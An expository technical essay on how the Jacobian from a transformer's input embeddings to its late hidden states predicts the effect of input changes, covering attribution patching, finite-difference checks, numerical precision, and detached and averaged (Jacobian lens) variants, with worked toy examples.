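# First-Order Sensitivity Analysis of Transformers: What the Jacobian from Input Embeddings to Late Hidden States Predicts, and Where It Fails

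## Background: from tokens to hidden states, and what a derivative predicts

A transformer is the type of neural network behind almost all current language models. It takes in a text as a sequence of vectors, one for each word or piece of a word, and passes them through a stack of layers, each of which computes a new vector for every position. First-order sensitivity analysis uses derivatives to study how those later vectors respond to a small change in an input vector. Anyone with the model's weights can compute, for a given text, the rate at which each number deep in the network changes with each number at the input. Multiplying these rates by a proposed change gives a prediction of its effect without running the model again. Researchers use such predictions to find the words on which a model's answer depends, and attackers use them to build adversarial inputs, which are altered on purpose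 to make the model go wrong. The prediction becomes exact only as the change shrinks to zero, and most changes that people care about, such as swapping one word for another, are considerably larger.

### One sentence through a transformer

The unfinished sentence "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave the bag to" is a standard test case in research on how language models work internally. GPT-2 Small, a twelve-layer model that OpenAI released in 2019, continues it with "Mary", as most readers would.

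A fixed procedure first splits the text into tokens, which are entries in a vocabulary of about 50,000 words, word fragments and punctuation marks. This sentence becomes fourteen tokens, including the comma. A table called the embedding matrix holds one row of numbers for each vocabulary entry (768 numbers in GPT-2 Small), and each token is replaced by its row. GPT-2 also adds a vector that encodes the token's position, so the two occurrences of "John" start out with slightly different vectors. A token's input embedding is the vector that enters the first layer.

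Each position carries one running vector through the layers. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) calls this vector the residual stream. It starts as the input embedding, and each layer computes an update from the current vector and adds it back. After any number of layers, the stream therefore equals the input embedding plus the sum of the updates so far. The hidden state at a position after a given layer is the value of the stream there, and a late hidden state is one from the last few layers.

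Each layer adds to the stream twice, first through its attention block, which is the only part of the network that moves information between positions. The block has several heads that work in parallel, twelve in GPT-2 Small. For each position, a head scores that position and all earlier ones, turns the scores into positive weights that sum to one, multiplies vectors from those positions by a fixed matrix, and adds their weighted sum to the stream. The head's output is a nonlinear function of its inputs because the head computes the weights from the same vectors that it mixes. With constant weights, the output would be linear.

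The feed-forward block comes next and processes each position separately. It multiplies the vector by a matrix to get a longer list of numbers, typically four times as long, applies the same nonlinear function to each number, and multiplies by another matrix to return to the original length. *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues, 2024) describes each number in the longer list, called a neuron, as how strongly the block detects some pattern. Each neuron's value scales its own fixed vector, and the block adds the scaled vectors to the stream.

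The model normalises the vector before each block and once more after the last layer. LayerNorm subtracts the mean of the entries and divides by their standard deviation. RMSNorm, which the Llama models use, skips the subtraction and divides by the root mean square. Both methods produce a vector of fixed length, however long the residual stream has grown, and then apply a learned rescaling to each coordinate. In GPT-2 Small, the length before rescaling is √768, or about 28.

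A transformer predicts the next token from the final hidden state at the last position. *Jacobian Scopes* (Liu, Zadeoğlu and colleagues, 2026) calls this state, after normalisation, y, and treats the network up to that point as one function of its T input embeddings, y = f(x₁, …, x_T). Multiplying y by the unembedding matrix gives one score, or logit, for each vocabulary entry. The softmax function turns the logits into probabilities by exponentiating each one and dividing by the sum of the exponentials. Nanda's *Attribution Patching* puts the logit for "Mary" about 3 above the logit for "John" on prompts like the example, which makes "Mary" roughly twenty times as probable, since e³ ≈ 20.

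Much of this computation is linear. Elhage and colleagues consider a transformer with no layers, which just multiplies an embedding by the unembedding matrix, so a derivative would predict its logits exactly. Every larger transformer also contains this direct path from embedding to output. Errors come from what the layers add: attention weights that change with the input, nonlinear functions in the feed-forward blocks, and normalization, which divides a vector by a length that depends on that vector.

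### Tokens are discrete, vectors are not

A derivative measures how an output responds to arbitrarily small changes in an input. Tokens are discrete, so they cannot change by small amounts. No vocabulary entry lies a hundredth of the way from "John" to "Mary". The embeddings of the two names, however, are points in a continuous space, which also contains the point a hundredth of the way between them. The layers can process that point even though it matches no token, because they only add, multiply and apply smooth nonlinear functions. Hidden states are therefore a differentiable function of the input embeddings, but not of the tokens. *Soft Teacher Forcing* (2026) writes the embeddings of the vocabulary V as a finite set {e_v} inside the continuous space ℝᵈ. GPT-2 Small has about 50,000 such embeddings, with d = 768.

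Experiments on "cramming" give some idea of how much lies between them. In *Progressive Cramming*, Tarasov, Lashukov and colleagues (2026) froze the weights of Meta's Llama-3.1-8B and used gradient-based optimisation to adjust a single input embedding until the model reproduced a passage of text from that vector alone. They lengthened the passage one token at a time until they could no longer find an embedding that reproduced it perfectly, reaching 1,438 tokens on average. Kuratov and colleagues had earlier reached 1,568 tokens with nearly perfect accuracy, but only in a test that supplied the correct preceding tokens at each step.

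No ordinary word has an effect remotely like this, and the crammed vectors are bad inputs in other respects. When Tarasov and colleagues placed one in front of a multiple-choice question, accuracy fell even with the original passage still in the context, and when the model had to generate its answers freely, it lost almost all of its ability. So a vector outside the vocabulary can produce behaviour that may be impossible to get from typed text. A derivative may therefore show great sensitivity along a direction in embedding space where there may be no word.

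Who can exploit such a direction depends on access to the model's weights. A chat user can supply only vectors from the embedding table, while someone with the weights can supply any vector. Developers have done this since at least 2021 with soft prompts, which are a few input vectors trained to steer a frozen model towards a task.

### The derivative as a prediction

For a function of one number, the derivative f′(x) is the slope at x, and it yields a forecast for nearby points:

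f(x + δ) ≈ f(x) + f′(x)·δ

The remainder is the true change minus the forecast change. If f is smooth, Taylor's theorem gives the remainder as ½f″(x)δ² plus a term that shrinks like δ³. A step ten times smaller therefore makes the remainder about a hundred times smaller, but the forecast change only ten times smaller. So the forecast becomes reliable for small steps wherever the slope is not zero. The same reasoning applies to a transformer, with a matrix of slopes, the Jacobian, in place of f′(x).

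Most modern transformers meet the smoothness condition. *When Attribution Patching Lies* (Zhang and Wang, 2026) points out that softmax and the common activation functions GeLU and SiLU are smooth, as is normalisation except near vectors whose entries have no variance. Smoothness guarantees that the derivative's forecast is accurate for small enough steps, but it doesn't determine how small they must be. For example, the function f(x) = 1 − exp(−5x) rises steeply from 0 at x = 0 and levels off just below 1. It gains 0.993 between x = 0 and x = 1, but its slope at x = 1 is only 0.034, so a forecast made there greatly underestimates the change from stepping back to 0. The forecast and actual changes for steps from x = 1 back towards 0 are as follows.

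| Step δ | Forecast change | True change | Remainder as a share of the true change |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.01 | −0.000337 | −0.000345 | 2.5% |
| −0.1 | −0.00337 | −0.00437 | 23% |
| −0.5 | −0.0168 | −0.0753 | 78% |
| −1 | −0.0337 | −0.993 | 97% |

The slope predicts the effect of the smallest step well, but it accounts for only about a thirtieth of the change over the full step. At x = 1 the function is saturated, meaning that it is nearly flat locally, although a larger change in its input would change its output a great deal. Sarpong and Commey (2026) point out in *Local Additive Feature Attribution* that a feature can change a prediction substantially and still receive a gradient near zero, which matters when ranking inputs by their gradients. A small slope supports the conclusion that small changes to an input have small effects, but the input may still be important.

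The derivative of the same function can also overestimate a change. At x = 0 the slope is 5, so it predicts that a step of +1 will increase the output by 5, about five times the actual increase.

At x = 1, the quadratic term for the full step back is −0.084, which brings the forecast to −0.118, still far from the actual change of −0.993. The second derivative is more useful as a warning. The quadratic term is two and a half times as large as the linear one, which suggests that the step has left the range where the slope is informative. Zhang and Wang use the same ratio to flag unreliable estimates in language models. The slopes at other points contain the missing information, and averaging f′ over the whole interval from 0 to 1 gives the true gain of 0.993. Integrated gradients, which Sundararajan and colleagues introduced in 2017, uses this fact, and Ferrando and colleagues name saturation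 among the problems that prompted the method. It typically requires 20 to 300 gradient evaluations, while the plain derivative requires one.

### Activation patching and attribution patching

Much of the evidence on linear prediction in language models comes from two techniques, activation patching and attribution patching. Activation patching measures an effect directly. A researcher runs the model on two prompts that differ in one detail, such as the sentence above and a version in which Mary gives the bag. The researcher then replaces one internal activation in one run, such as a hidden state or the output of a single attention head, with its value from the other run, reruns the rest of the model and records the change in an output score, such as the logit of "Mary" minus the logit of "John". Attribution patching, which Nanda proposed, estimates the same change from a gradient, without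 the rerun. If a is the original activation, a + δ the replacement and M the score, activation patching gives M(a + δ) − M(a), and attribution patching gives ∇M(a)·δ, the slope along each coordinate times the change in that coordinate, summed over all coordinates. Activation patching needs a separate run for every component, and Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues (2024), in *AtP*, count 2.7 billion neuron activations for a single prompt of 1,024 tokens in Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter model from DeepMind. Attribution patching estimates the effects of all of them with two ordinary runs and one backward pass, which computes the gradients.

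Both errors of the toy function occur in real models. Kramár and colleagues patched the vectors from which attention heads compute their scores in the open model Pythia-12B and found many large effects that the gradient estimates had missed. They attributed these misses mainly to attention weights on a flat part of the softmax. *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery* (2023) reports overestimates. Along one connection between components, the output score followed a concave curve as the activation moved towards its replacement, so the initial slope overestimated the total change. Over all the connections in that comparison, the estimates were about twice as large as the measured effects and correlated with them only weakly (R² = 0.27).

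These experiments changed an internal activation and measured the effect on an output score. A change to an input embedding passes through the whole network, so good accuracy at a late attention head, for example, is weak evidence of good accuracy from the input. The two settings coincide only at the residual stream just before the first layer. The two sentences differ only in the second "John", so replacing the vector at that position with the one from the other sentence is equivalent to replacing the word. Nanda judges the linear estimate to be decent for small activations such as head outputs and bad for large ones such as a residual stream, which is discouraging for predicting word replacements from a single derivative.

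What does the Jacobian from an input embedding to a late hidden state predict, and which input changes does it predict will affect that state most? How far from the original text does the prediction hold before the remainder dominates? What does this imply for adversarial inputs, given that an attacker with access to the embedding vectors can make changes small enough for the derivative to apply, while an attacker who can only edit the text has to replace whole words?

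## The Jacobian from input embeddings to a late hidden state

A late hidden state depends on many input embeddings at once, so its derivative comes in pieces, one for each position. Take y = f(x₁, …, x_T) as before, where y is the normalised final hidden state at the last position. Each x_t holds d numbers, and so does y. Liu and colleagues define the piece that belongs to position t as

J_t = ∂y/∂x_t

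This block is a d × d matrix. Its entry in row i and column k is the rate at which the i-th number of y changes with the k-th number of x_t while all other inputs stay fixed. In Llama 3.2 3B, d is 3,072, so every token in a prompt has its own 3,072 × 3,072 matrix. If the embeddings change by δx₁, …, δx_T, the first-order prediction is the sum

δy ≈ J₁δx₁ + J₂δx₂ + … + J_Tδx_T

If an attacker alters one embedding, the prediction uses only one of these terms. When several embeddings change, the prediction is the sum of their separate effects, so any effect that two tokens have only in combination is part of the remainder. Each block also depends on the whole prompt, so replacing one token changes the blocks for the others.

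The Jacobian describes changes in y, not y itself. Golden (2025), in *Large Language Models are Locally Linear Mappings*, multiplied each block by its own embedding and added the products for several Llama, Qwen and Gemma models. The sums did not match the models' outputs.

The definition also works for other late states. In *From Flat Facts to Sharp Hallucinations*, Liew, Tan and Abdul Majeed (2026) use a Jacobian to propagate noise from the input embeddings to the state that enters the final block. They claim only that the argument they build on it is accurate to first order near the original input.

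### Why later positions have zero blocks

For a hidden state at position s, the Jacobian blocks for all later positions are exactly zero. Only attention carries information between positions, and each attention head sets the score of every later position to minus infinity before the softmax (*Lost in the Middle at Birth*, 2026). The exponential of minus infinity is 0, so a later vector gets zero weight whatever it contains.

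In the sentence about John and Mary, the first "John" is token 2 and the second is token 10. Replacing the second leaves the hidden states at positions 1 to 9 unchanged in every layer. The derivatives of those states with respect to token 10's embedding are zero, and they correctly predict the effect of large changes as well as small ones. This is not true of a saturated function, where the derivative can be zero even though a large change in the input would change the output. Only the last position's state can depend on the entire prompt.

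### The chain rule through the layers

To build J_t, stack the hidden states of all T positions after layer ℓ into one long vector h_ℓ, with h₀ holding the input embeddings. Each layer adds an update to the vector it receives, so its derivative has the form I + A_ℓ. The identity matrix I comes from carrying the old vector forward, and A_ℓ is the derivative of what the layer adds. The chain rule multiplies these matrices together, with the first layer on the right:

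∂h_L/∂h₀ = (I + A_L) ⋯ (I + A₂)(I + A₁)

The final normalisation contributes one more matrix on the left. J_t is then the block in the row of the last position and the column of position t. For two layers, leaving out that last matrix, the product multiplies out to

(I + A₂)(I + A₁) = I + A₁ + A₂ + A₂A₁

The first term is the direct path, which carries a change in an embedding to the end unaltered. A₁ and A₂ are the one-layer paths, where the change alters what one layer adds and bypasses the other. A₂A₁ is the two-layer path, where the change alters what the first layer adds, and this in turn alters what the second layer adds. The expansion is exact, but its terms are not independent, because A₂ is the derivative at the state the first layer produces.

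The identity matrix links each position only to itself, so the direct path contributes only to J_T. An earlier token can affect the last position only through attention in at least one layer. The effect may also pass through a third position. For example, a change at "John" can alter the state at "gave" in the first layer, which can then alter the state at the last position in the second. *Hierarchical Token Prepending* (2025) writes the paths through a deeper model as nested sums in which each step stays at the same position or moves to a later one.

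Each block doubles the number of paths. GPT-2 Small has 24 blocks, counting attention and feed-forward separately, so it has 2²⁴ paths, or about 17 million. Everett (2026), in *Transforming Rank*, grouped the paths by how many blocks they pass through and measured the size of each group's contribution from the network's input to its last residual state. Short paths dominated in networks of 48 blocks, but these networks were untrained and had no attention, so the result may not hold for a trained language model. *Exact Attention Sensitivity and the Geometry of Transformer Stability* (2026) separates the identity and one-layer terms of a similar expansion and combines all longer paths into a single term. Dropping that term would make the Jacobian approximate and add an error to the remainder.

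Whether the direct path contributes an unmodified identity term depends on where the model applies normalisation. The original 2017 transformer normalised the stream after each addition, so each layer's derivative was a normalisation matrix times (I + A_ℓ), and even the direct path was multiplied by all of those matrices. Most current models normalise only the input of each block, which leaves the direct path unchanged until the final normalisation.

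### A worked example

A toy model has one position, two layers and d = 2, and its input embedding is (a, b). The first layer adds a² to the second number. The second layer adds the product of the two current numbers to the first number. Starting from (1, 2), the state is (1, 3) after the first layer and (4, 3) after the second.

The slope of a² at a = 1 is 2, and the slope of a product with respect to either factor is the other factor. With a semicolon between rows, the derivatives of the two updates are therefore

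A₁ = [0 0; 2 0] and A₂ = [3 1; 0 0]

Multiplying out gives J = [6 1; 2 1]. The 6 in the top left corner is the rate at which the first output changes with a. The direct path contributes 1, the second layer alone 3, and the two-layer path 2. If a increases by 0.1, the predicted change in the output is 0.1 times the first column of J, or (0.6, 0.2). Running the toy model on (1.1, 2) gives (4.631, 3.21), a true change of (0.631, 0.21).

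| Change in a | Predicted output change | True output change | Length of remainder as a share of true change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | (0.06, 0.02) | (0.0603, 0.0201) | 0.5% |
| 0.1 | (0.6, 0.2) | (0.631, 0.21) | 4.9% |
| 1 | (6, 2) | (10, 3) | 39% |

### Computing with the Jacobian without building it

Most applications need only the product of the Jacobian with a vector. Standard deep-learning libraries compute such products by automatic differentiation, layer by layer in either direction.

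A Jacobian-vector product carries one change in the input embeddings forward, multiplying it by I + A₁, then by I + A₂, and so on to the last layer. In the toy model, the input change (1, 0) becomes (1, 2) after the first layer and (6, 2), the first column of J, after the second. This method suits someone who has a particular input change in mind, such as the difference between two word embeddings, and wants the predicted change in all d numbers of y.

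A vector-Jacobian product starts with a direction v in the output. It multiplies vᵀ by the last layer's matrix first and works back to the embeddings. For the first output of the toy model, v = (1, 0). Multiplying vᵀ by the second layer's matrix gives (4, 1), and multiplying that by the first layer's matrix gives (6, 1), the top row of J. In a transformer, a single backward pass gives vᵀJ_t for every position t, because it ends at the embeddings of all positions.

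Liu and colleagues use the length of vᵀJ_t to score the influence of token t. To first order, this length is the largest possible change along v per unit length of change in x_t. On one graphics card, their backward pass took 0.027 seconds for a short translation prompt, compared with 0.069 seconds for the forward pass. In training, the backward pass usually takes longer, but this one skips the gradients for the model's weights.

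Computing the full J_t takes d backward passes, one for each row, and the same passes also yield the blocks for all other positions. Forward products would take d passes for each position. For a model with d = 4,096 and a prompt of 1,000 tokens, computing all the blocks takes 4,096 backward passes or about 4.1 million forward ones.

Storage is the harder limit. The full matrix for such a prompt has 4,096 rows and 4,096,000 columns, or about 16.8 billion entries, which take up 67 GB as 32-bit numbers. Llama-3.1-8B has d = 4,096, so the Jacobian of one hidden state on one such prompt has about twice as many entries as the model has weights. A single block takes up a manageable 67 MB.

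Researchers who want complete matrices often study one layer at a time. *Dynamics of the Transformer Residual Stream* (2026) computed exact 4,096 × 4,096 Jacobians for individual layers of Llama and OLMo models, from the layer's input state to its output state, using 1,000 samples per layer. Each computation passed a single token's vector through an isolated copy of the layer. With only one token, the attention weight is always exactly 1, so these matrices omit the part of the derivative that comes from changes in attention weights. Multiplying them together would not produce J_t for a real prompt.

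### Checking the derivative with finite differences

A modified gradient rule or a bug can make automatic differentiation return the wrong matrix without any error message. The usual test is to run the model twice. For an input direction v of length 1 and a small step ε, the quotient

(f(x + εv) − f(x)) / ε

should be close to the Jacobian-vector product Jv. Its accuracy depends on ε in two opposite ways. A large step lets curvature in, and the resulting error grows roughly in proportion to ε. With a small step the two outputs are nearly equal, and subtracting them leaves mostly rounding error, which the division by ε then magnifies.

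Computers store a number with a fixed count of significant digits, so the gaps between representable numbers grow as the numbers get larger. Near 1, the gap is about 0.0000001 in 32-bit arithmetic. In the two common 16-bit formats, it is about 0.001 (float16) and 0.008 (bfloat16). *Induced Numerical Instability* (2026) bounds the resulting error in a function's output by two main terms: the rounding error of the input, multiplied by how strongly the function can amplify it, and the rounding error of the output.

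The toy model shows both problems. The true derivative of its first output with respect to a is 6. The last column below is calculated as if the computer rounded only the input and the final output to float16 and did everything else exactly.

| Step ε | Estimate in exact arithmetic | Estimate with float16 rounding |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 6.31 | 6.29 |
| 0.01 | 6.03 | 5.86 |
| 0.001 | 6.003 | 7.81 |
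| 0.0001 | 6.0003 | 0 |

At the smallest step, 1.0001 rounds back to 1, so the model receives the same input twice. The best step here is about 0.04, and its combined error can still reach about 4%. In 32-bit arithmetic, the best step is near 0.0004, with an error below 0.05%. Real models round after each of many operations, so their errors are harder to bound.

Islam, Villarreal and colleagues (2026), in *Numerical Instability and Chaos*, found the same pattern in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. They changed the input embeddings of "The capital of France is" and read the final hidden state, using 32-bit arithmetic. The Jacobian's largest gain was 615, so no tiny change should grow by more than that factor, yet a single finite difference gave more than 900. When they averaged the outputs over about 100 slightly jittered copies of the inputs, the estimate settled near 600. Changes of up to about 10⁻¹⁰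 typically left every bit of the hidden state the same, and this threshold was similar for directions with true gains from 615 to almost zero. With steps of 0.1, the more sensitive directions produced larger responses, broadly as the Jacobian predicts.

Islam and colleagues call the small-step behaviour chaotic, and it is an obstacle to reproducing a model's outputs exactly. But it is weak evidence against the Jacobian because, as they say, they are describing the program with its rounding rather than the ideal derivative. The behaviour also moved to larger steps in bfloat16 and smaller ones in 64-bit arithmetic, as expected of a rounding effect. For first-order prediction, a deployed model therefore has a smallest useful step as well as a largest one. Rounding erases or obscures the effects of changes below this range, and curvature makes the predictions inaccurate above it.

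A sound check therefore uses 32-bit or 64-bit arithmetic and tries several step sizes to find a range where the estimate barely changes. Stepping in both directions and dividing f(x + εv) − f(x − εv) by 2ε also helps, because it cancels the leading curvature error. At ε = 0.1, this changes the toy estimate from 6.31 to 6.01 in exact arithmetic.

Automatic differentiation doesn't subtract two nearly equal outputs, so it avoids the worst of this problem, but its matrices still contain rounding error. Golden also built a modified Jacobian that should reproduce a model's output exactly when multiplied by the input embeddings. The relative error was about 10⁻⁶ in float32 and 10⁻³ in float16.

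### Reading a hidden state, a logit or a probability

The accuracy of a linear prediction depends on whether it is for the hidden state or the next word. The logits are z = Wy, where W is the unembedding matrix, so going from the hidden state to the logits adds no new nonlinearity, and any error in a predicted logit comes from the remainder in y. The derivative of a token's logit is that token's row of W multiplied by J_t. One vector-Jacobian product with that row as v computes this derivative for all positions.

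Probabilities are different, because the softmax bends the response again. If p is the vector of probabilities, its derivative with respect to an input embedding is

∂p/∂x_t = (diag(p) − ppᵀ) W J_t

where diag(p) is the matrix with p on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere. *Beyond Confidence* (2026), which studies the step from hidden state to probabilities, notes that this derivative depends on the current output distribution. When one token already has nearly all the probability, the factor in brackets is close to zero, and so is the whole derivative, however strongly the hidden state responds.

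Suppose "Mary" and "John" are the only candidates and the logit of "Mary" is 3 higher, which gives "Mary" a probability of 0.953. The slope of that probability with respect to the logit difference is 0.953 × 0.047 ≈ 0.045. Now suppose an input change lowers the difference by 6, and the Jacobian predicts this drop perfectly. Linearising the probability gives 0.953 − 6 × 0.045 ≈ 0.68, which still favours "Mary". Applying the softmax to the predicted logits gives the true probability, 0.047, and correctly shows the answer flipping to "John". For anything beyond a tiny change, it is better to predict the logits linearly and then apply the softmax exactly.

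A further option is to measure how far the whole distribution moves. The standard measure is the KL divergence, which is zero when two distributions are equal and positive otherwise. Since it has its minimum at the unchanged input, its gradient there is zero, and a first-order prediction would be that no input change ever matters. Liu and colleagues therefore use the second-order term,

KL ≈ ½ δx_tᵀ J_tᵀ F J_t δx_t, with F = Wᵀ(diag(p) − ppᵀ)W

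The second-order formula requires only the ordinary Jacobian, because the network's second derivatives are multiplied by the gradient of the KL divergence, which is zero at this point. The formula still holds only for small changes.

How much this choice matters varies by model. Liu and colleagues ranked the tokens of a passage by influence, replaced the embeddings of the top-ranked ones with zeros and measured the change in the log-probability of the correct next word, so a more negative score means a better ranking. On a benchmark of narrative passages, ranking by the correct word's logit scored −1.30 for Llama-3.2 1B, ranking by the distribution's most sensitive direction scored −1.32, and random choice scored −0.26. The gap between the two rankings was somewhat wider for Qwen2.5 3B, at −1.34 against −1.41. Because zeroing an embedding is a large change, these scores show that the derivative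 can pick out tokens that matter, but not whether it predicts the size of the effect.

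## Two other linear maps called Jacobians: frozen and averaged

Recent work on language models uses the name "Jacobian" for two other matrices. Researchers compute the first by freezing parts of the network before differentiating, and the second by averaging derivatives over many texts. Each matrix is d × d, like a block of the ordinary Jacobian, but neither gives the first-order prediction for a particular text.

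### Freezing the network at one input

Mohan and colleagues showed in 2019 that the ordinary Jacobian times the input exactly equals the output (y = Jx) in certain image-denoising networks, where doubling the input always doubles the output. Transformers lack this property, but Golden (2025) makes the equation hold for them by changing what gets differentiated, in *Equivalent Linear Mappings of Large Language Models*, a later version of the paper discussed above.

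The method relies on the fact that each nonlinear step in many open models has the form A(x)·x, a factor that depends on the input times the input itself. In an attention head, A(x) consists of the attention weights. In normalisation, it is one divided by the size of the vector. In the activation function x·sigmoid(x), where sigmoid(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ), it is the sigmoid, which acts as a gate between 0 and 1. Golden runs the model on a text, holds every such factor at its computed value, and differentiates what remains. The command that excludes a quantity from differentiation is called "detach", hence the name detached Jacobian. The procedure gives one matrix J⁺_t per token, and together they satisfy

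y = J⁺₁x₁ + J⁺₂x₂ + … + J⁺_T x_T

provided that the model's linear layers add no constants. Golden tested this on Llama 3, Gemma 3 and Qwen 3 models of up to 14 billion parameters, with further demonstrations on Phi 4, OLMo 2 and others. In 64-bit arithmetic, the length of the error was about 10⁻¹⁴ of the length of the output. An error this small is what rounding alone would produce, because the equation is an algebraic identity. The test therefore confirms that the code freezes the right factors, but it is not evidence for any particular account of how the model works.

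The function x·sigmoid(x) shows what freezing leaves out. At x = 2, the sigmoid is 0.881 and the function's value is 0.881 × 2 = 1.762. The frozen coefficient is 0.881, so it reproduces the value exactly. By the product rule, however, the true derivative is

sigmoid(x) + x·sigmoid′(x) = 0.881 + 0.210 = 1.091

The second term describes how the gate itself responds to the input, and freezing removes it.

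| Step from x = 2 | Change predicted by frozen coefficient | Change predicted by true derivative | True change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.0088 | 0.0109 | 0.0109 |
| 0.1 | 0.088 | 0.109 | 0.109 |
| 1 | 0.881 | 1.091 | 1.096 |
| −2 | −1.762 | −2.182 | −1.762 |

The frozen coefficient is the slope of the straight line from the origin to the curve at x = 2, while the derivative is the slope of the curve there. The frozen coefficient is therefore exact for the step from x = 2 back to zero. For small steps it is about 19% too low, and a smaller step does not reduce this percentage error because the missing term shrinks only in proportion to the change.

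The difference is starker for RMSNorm, which returns practically the same output when its input vector grows by 10%. The ordinary derivative correctly predicts no change, but the derivative with the divisor frozen predicts that the output also grows by 10%.

In attention, freezing affects which token gets credit. Suppose a word matters only because it makes a head attend to "Mary". The detached Jacobian credits the head's output to "Mary", whose vector the head copies, and gives the other word no credit for redirecting the attention. The product J⁺_t x_t also doesn't measure the effect of deleting token t, because deleting it would change the frozen factors for the other tokens.

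Golden warns that the detached Jacobian is accurate only at the input where it was computed and would be extremely different a short distance away. The paper therefore calls the models "pointwise" linear, although its earlier title called them "locally" linear. Golden adds that nearby inputs matter less for language models, since real text supplies only vectors from the embedding table. This is a fair defence for analysing a given text, but it doesn't help predict the effect of replacing a word, because the correct matrices for the new text are available only after running the model on it.

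The matrices do contain recognisable content. For "The bridge out of Marin is the", Golden decoded the output directions that the matrices amplify most into tokens, which included "bridge", "highway" and "exit" in the later layers of Qwen 3 14B. In a pilot experiment, Golden computed a detached Jacobian on "The Golden Gate" and mixed its output into a middle layer while Qwen 3 8B processed "Here is a painting of the". The model continued the prompt with the Golden Gate Bridge in San Francisco. The model may not be most sensitive to the input directions that a detached Jacobian amplifies most, because sensitivity also depends on the terms that freezing removes.

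### Averaging over a thousand texts

The averaged matrix comes from researchers at Anthropic. Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, wanted to find directions in a model's middle layers that dispose it to say a given word, either immediately or later in the text. Their method, the Jacobian lens, starts from ordinary derivatives. Let h_ℓ(t) be the hidden state at position t after layer ℓ, and h_L(t′) the final hidden state at position t′. The lens matrix for layer ℓ is

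J̄_ℓ = average of ∂h_L(t′)/∂h_ℓ(t)

over all positions t, all positions t′ from t onwards, and a collection of 1,000 texts of 128 tokens each. The derivative is thus taken with respect to a middle-layer state, not an input embedding, and its effect is read in a late hidden state at the same position and every later one. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, the researchers read the effect one layer before the end, because including the last layer sometimes made the results noisier.

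They average because the Jacobian for a single text mixes a concept's general effect on the output with effects specific to how the concept is used in that text. In a prompt that asks for the opposite of a word, for instance, strengthening the direction for "hot" might make the model more likely to say "cold". Over many ordinary texts, the same direction might mostly promote "hot", and the average is meant to isolate this general effect.

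To read a hidden state h, the researchers multiply it by J̄_ℓ and then apply the model's usual last steps:

lens(h) = softmax(W norm(J̄_ℓ h))

where W is the unembedding matrix. The result is a score for every vocabulary entry. An older method, the logit lens, does the same without J̄_ℓ, as if middle and final layers represented words in the same way. Each row of WJ̄_ℓ also gives a direction in the middle layer for one word, which allows a causal test. When Gurnee and colleagues asked Sonnet 4.5 to think of a sport and then name it, "Soccer" ranked high in the lens just before the answer. They exchanged the state's component along the "Soccer" direction for an equal one along "Rugby", and the model answered "Rugby". In tests over fourteen categories, such swaps brought the new word into the model's five most likely answers in 88% of trials.

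This is good evidence that the directions influence the model's output, but the lens predicts the next word poorly. A derivative approximates the effect of a small change, whereas the lens multiplies the entire hidden state, so J̄_ℓ h need not resemble the final state. Gurnee and colleagues compared the lens with the logit lens and the tuned lens, which fits a linear map in each layer to match the model's output. Through most of the network, the Jacobian lens matched the model's next-word probabilities worst. They regard this as an advantage, since they are looking for concepts that the model uses on the way to an answer and may never output. On six sets of prompts with a known intermediate concept, their lens recovered that concept more reliably than either alternative. In roughly the first third of the layers, however, its readings were mostly noise, so it reveals little about input embeddings.

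Gurnee and colleagues also tried a partly frozen version. They blocked the derivative through the queries and keys, the vectors from which an attention head computes its scores, to separate what a head moves between positions from where it attends. This holds the attention weights fixed, as in the detached Jacobian, but still differentiates the gates and normalisation. Two further variants counted only the effect on the same position or only the effects on later ones. The different versions of the lens performed fairly similarly, though freezing attention could strengthen the causal effect, which they measured by removing a concept's direction from the hidden state and recording how far the output probabilities moved. The choice of texts made little difference either, and with as few as ten texts the lens already beat both alternatives.

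### What survives an average

An average Jacobian may not resemble any of the matrices it averages. For example, if an output has slope +1 along some hidden-state direction in one context and slope −1 in another, the average slope is zero, even though the output is sensitive to that direction in both contexts. *A Mathematical Theory of the Jacobian Lens* (Ostrow, Qian et al., 2026) gives the example of a text that adds the rule "today is opposite day", which changes how a model should process everything else.

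Averaging can also hide which directions are sensitive, even when no entries cancel. The matrix [3 0; 0 1] has a gain of 3 along the first axis and 1 along the second, and [1 0; 0 3] has the reverse. Their average, [2 0; 0 2], has the same gain of 2 in every direction.

Ostrow and colleagues checked whether this happens in real models by computing 768 Jacobians for each of four models, including Llama-3.2-3B and Qwen3-14B, on texts ranging from Wikipedia articles to recipes and computer code. Each Jacobian ran from a middle layer to the last layer, one token ahead. They compared the 100 largest gains of each matrix with those of the average and plotted the results in two dimensions to show how the average can differ from the individual Jacobians. The comparison is visual, so it doesn't measure how badly the average would predict the response in a particular text.

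They also derived an exact formula for what the average retains. For an input direction v of length 1,

gain of the average along v = a(v) × ρ_τ(v) × ρ_c(v)

The magnitude a(v) is the average length of the response, over all contexts and all distances between the changed position and the one being read. The lag coherence ρ_τ(v) is the fraction of that length that remains after averaging the responses over distances within each context. The context coherence ρ_c(v) is the fraction of the remaining length that is left after also averaging over contexts. Both fractions lie between 0 and 1. They equal 1 when all the responses point the same way, and fall when responses partly cancel. With two equally common contexts and no variation over distance (ρ_τ = 1), the formula gives the following:

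| Slopes in the two contexts | Magnitude a | Context coherence ρ_c | Gain of the average |
|---|---|---|---|
| +1 and +1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| +3 and −1 | 2 | 0.5 | 1 |
| +0.2 and +0.2 | 0.2 | 1 | 0.2 |
| +1 and −1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

The lens matrix therefore gives more weight to a weak but consistent effect than to one five times stronger that changes sign. This may be why freezing attention doesn't make the lens worse. If the effects that pass through the attention weights vary a lot between texts, averaging would remove much of them anyway.

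Ostrow and colleagues tested the theory on two-layer transformers trained to predict symbols that depended on three hidden variables. They varied how long each variable persisted, how quickly it rotated through its states, and how often a second signal reversed its meaning. The lens ranked the variables in the predicted order almost every time, though the results for reversals were noisier. The formula holds for any set of Jacobians, but it is less certain that it explains the results in Claude, because Ostrow and colleagues tested the theory's predictions only on toy models. The theory fits one of Gurnee and colleagues' findings, that sparse combinations of lens directions account for at most 10% of the variance in hidden states. A direction can have a large, consistent effect on the output even if hidden states vary little along it.

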